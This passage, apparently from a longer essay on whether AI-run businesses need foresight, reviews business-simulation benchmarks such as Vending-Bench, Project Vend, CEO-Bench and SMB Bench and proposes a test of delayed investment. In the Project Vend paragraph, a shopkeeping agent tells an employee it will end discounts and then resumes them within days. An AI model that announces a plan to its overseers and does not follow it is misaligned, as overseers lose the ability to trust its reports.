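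The supplier strategy is easier to learn from in one respect, because a firm can see whether it has components during a shortage. But the firm still has to work out which of its decisions mattered, and it may not face another shortage for decades. Explicit causal analysis is therefore a more promising way to learn than repetition, which supports the view that such strategies require foresight.

However, a firm can repeat a success that it admits it doesn't understand. According to Zollo, Intel's managers were not sure what gave their factories high yields, so they copied successful factories down to the colour of the walls and the size of the screws. Intel deliberately copied details that might not matter, because that was safer than guessing which ones did, whereas training on final results can keep irrelevant details by accident, like the repainted offices. Copying works for building the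 same factory again, but gives little guidance on a strategy that has never succeeded.

### A vending machine and an office shop

An AI-run firm could avoid some of these difficulties, because it can keep a complete record of its decisions and developers can run the same business many times in simulation. Researchers have begun to test agents this way, though nearly always with a single agent running the business.

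In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs one simulated vending machine. A run lasts roughly 2,000 messages, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026). Some runs by these early-2025 models were very profitable, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically the agent misunderstood its situation, for example believing that an order had already arrived, and then got sidetracked or gave up. This usually happened well after the model's memory was full, so a lack of space did not directly explain it. The agent had no large investment to make, so its main problem was staying coherent.

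Andon Labs, which built the simulation, extended it to a full year in Vending-Bench 2 and included dishonest or difficult suppliers. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a related version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. A longer run does not necessarily mean a longer delay before each payoff, because an agent can run a vending machine for a year while earning back the cost of each delivery within days.

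In Project Vend (2025), also with Andon Labs, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave too many discounts. When an employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced a plan to end them, then offered them again within days. In a second phase, newer models did better, and Anthropic added another agent as chief executive, which approved most of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers generously. Neither phase involved a long investment, but the discounts are an early example of an agent stating a plan and then not following it.

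### Businesses in which agents must prepare

Other simulations require agents to act before a need arises. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a company's finances for 132 simulated months. Each month the agent can close the books, ask for outside money or do nothing. If a request succeeds, the money arrives one to six months later. The run ends if cash falls below zero.

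This resembles the first step of the supplier strategy, the cash reserve. Each delay is equally likely, so if the company will run out of money in three months, the money from a successful request arrives in time in only half of cases. To be safe, the agent has to ask six months ahead. Among eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full period, and one small model did much better than another more than 40 times its size. The agents could order a cash-flow projection, but its quality depended on the assumptions they supplied, and access to it was evidently not enough for most of them to survive. We can't tell from the survival rate alone whether they failed to look ahead or made other mistakes.

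*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing a strategy with delayed payoff. An agent runs a software start-up for 500 simulated days, beginning with $1 million and no customers. It can buy computing capacity, develop the product, advertise and start research projects. A research project costs money immediately but can attract or keep customers only after it improves the product, which takes an uncertain amount of time. Chen and colleagues designed the simulation to require large investments that pay back much later, and contrast it with Vending-Bench, where success can build up steadily.

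They ran each of 16 models three times and reported the best run.

| Who ran the company | Final cash in the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| The other 13 models | Less than $0.4 million | From 0 to 3 |
| Fixed rules without a language model | $15.8 million | – |

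The fixed rules set prices once, concentrated advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusted capacity to recent use. They beat every model without predicting anything during the run, which supports critics of the foresight argument. However, Chen and colleagues wrote the template for the rules and searched for the best settings by testing versions in the simulator. The planning took place before the run, as it does when a developer tests supplier strategies in a simulated market. Their rough upper estimate of what a company could earn is $2.2 billion, so neither the rules nor the agents came close to the best possible strategy.

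The poor results also do not show that delay was the main difficulty. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting cash. Agents may be bad at coordinating the parts of a business, or 50 days may be too short for any investment to pay for itself.

*SidConArena* (2026), which tests agents in a bargaining game, provides more direct evidence of a failure to invest. Good players buy productive assets early, use them to produce more, and turn the proceeds into points at the end. In a typical failure, an agent made trades that looked sensible at the time but did not acquire productive assets early enough, so it later had little to convert into points. The paper names long-horizon investment planning as a major failure mode.

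None of these simulations tests a company made of several agents with different jobs. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has six agents over 90 days, but each runs a separate firm in a coffee supply chain and tries to maximise its own income. The agents resemble the industry around the supplier firm more than its departments.

### Plans in the notes and habits in the purchases

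The logs from CEO-Bench contain many stated plans. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote memos with instructions like "if this happens, do that". Near the end of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that predicted its cash over the remaining weeks under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. The agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead each week. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weaker models.

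This is good evidence that the stronger agents had useful world models, but weaker evidence that their plans caused their success. Chen and colleagues measured planning partly by how often an agent used the word "if", which a cautious writer might use often without planning well. They also compared only five models on these measures, so general ability could explain both the better forecasts and the higher profits.

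*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) compares what agents wrote with what they did. In its simulation, SMB Bench, an agent spends 90 days buying fresh produce for a wholesaler. The agent starts a new conversation every morning and can rely only on business records and its own notes. The study includes 859 valid runs across 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

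Only three models beat a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 per run on average. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749. A scripted buyer that used expert practices earned $10,795, and a program that could see the future earned $16,923. The difference between the last two, about $6,100, is a rough estimate of how much perfect knowledge of the future added to good routines.

In a closer study of nine models, Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which an agent wrote down a numerical forecast of demand. In 107 of them, the agent stocked less than 60% of the amount it had predicted. GPT-6 Astra once noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days and planned a modest increase, but it kept ordering too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. When the team replayed a set of such episodes for two models, placing the orders that the agents' notes called for,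 the business gained 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

The simulation also includes a small strategy with delayed payoff. When the wholesaler can't fill a customer's order, it can buy the missing produce locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. This usually loses money that day. In some versions of the simulation it pays off later, because customers who receive too little reduce their orders over the following weeks. Customers in the normal version don't do this, but the agent can't tell the versions apart on the first day.

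Customers reacted in this way in 323 of the runs. In 69 of these, the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders. It then protected all its customers within three days in only 12 of those 69 runs. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days. In the clearest success, a Gemini 4 Argon agent noticed that two protected customers had kept ordering while four unprotected ones had cut their orders by about half, and it protected those four that morning.

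Comparing the paired versions helps separate foresight from habit. An agent that protects customers because it expects to lose their future orders otherwise should do so more often when customers react. Between day 14 and day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection by 13 percentage points in the version with reacting customers, but by 26 points in the normal version. The increase therefore had some other cause, perhaps a general tendency to become more careful. None of the nine models showed a reliably larger increase when customers reacted. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon already protected nearly all customers by day 14, so they may have learned earlier or acquired the habit in training.

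Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by letting it continue from situations recorded in earlier runs, and tested it on a business it had not seen. Under the same instructions, the agent withdrew protection 5.8 times per run before training and 1.0 times after. The share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. But the agent's ability to recognise that empty shelves hide demand hardly changed, rising from 84.7% to 85.6%.

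This gives some support to the reply from end-to-end training, because the agent behaved more consistently without a matching improvement in that part of its understanding. But the team also gave it rules drawn from business records, so it wasn't guided by outcomes alone. The estimated gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, which is too uncertain to count as an improvement. The agent had learned one step of a strategy but not how to coordinate it with the others. It still stocked too little early in the run, so protecting customers more reliably made it depend more on expensive emergency supplies.

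### A test of delayed investment

None of the trials described here isolates the effect of a delayed investment. In CEO-Bench, research spending is combined with pricing, advertising and many other decisions. In SMB Bench, an agent can protect a customer with a single command, and the benefit comes within weeks. A direct test would need a series of investments that bring no benefit until all of them have been made.

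The paired design of SMB Bench could be adapted to the supplier firm. Two simulated worlds would look identical at first. After six months, reports from component makers would show demand outgrowing capacity in one world but not in the other. A shortage would follow in the first world two years later. In both worlds, the firm could build up cash, buy a supplier and expand its plant, but each step would bring only costs unless a shortage came. A third world, in which every step paid off immediately, would test whether the agents could carry out the steps.

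| What the company does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Invests only in the world where a shortage is coming | It predicts the shortage from the reports |
| Invests equally often in both worlds | Habit, or a plan the agents have read |
| Invests only when each step pays at once | Local search |
| Invests only after training runs that ended in a shortage | Learning from final results |

To make an inherited plan less likely, the experimenters would have to invent the component and the industry, and check how often the bare model proposes the whole strategy. Even then, a company that invests in the right world might be reacting to such reports out of learned habit. The experimenters could check for this, as in the takeover law example, by making the plant take longer to build and seeing whether the company starts earlier.

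Experimenters could also test whether a written plan guides the company. SMB Bench can restart a run from any recorded morning, and the agent carries its reasoning from one day to the next only through its notes. They could restart the same morning twice, once with the original notes and once with the investment plan removed. If the company invested just as often without the plan, either the plan had no effect or the agents could work it out again from the records. With several agents, they could remove one department's notes at a time, or the messages between departments, to find out where the plan was stored.

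Such a test would need more runs than the three per model in CEO-Bench. To distinguish a company that invests in 10% of runs from one that invests in 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, one would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 59

runs in each world. The best run of Claude Fable 5 in CEO-Bench cost $265 in fees for the model. At that price, 118 runs would cost about $31,000, and a company of six agents might cost several times as much.
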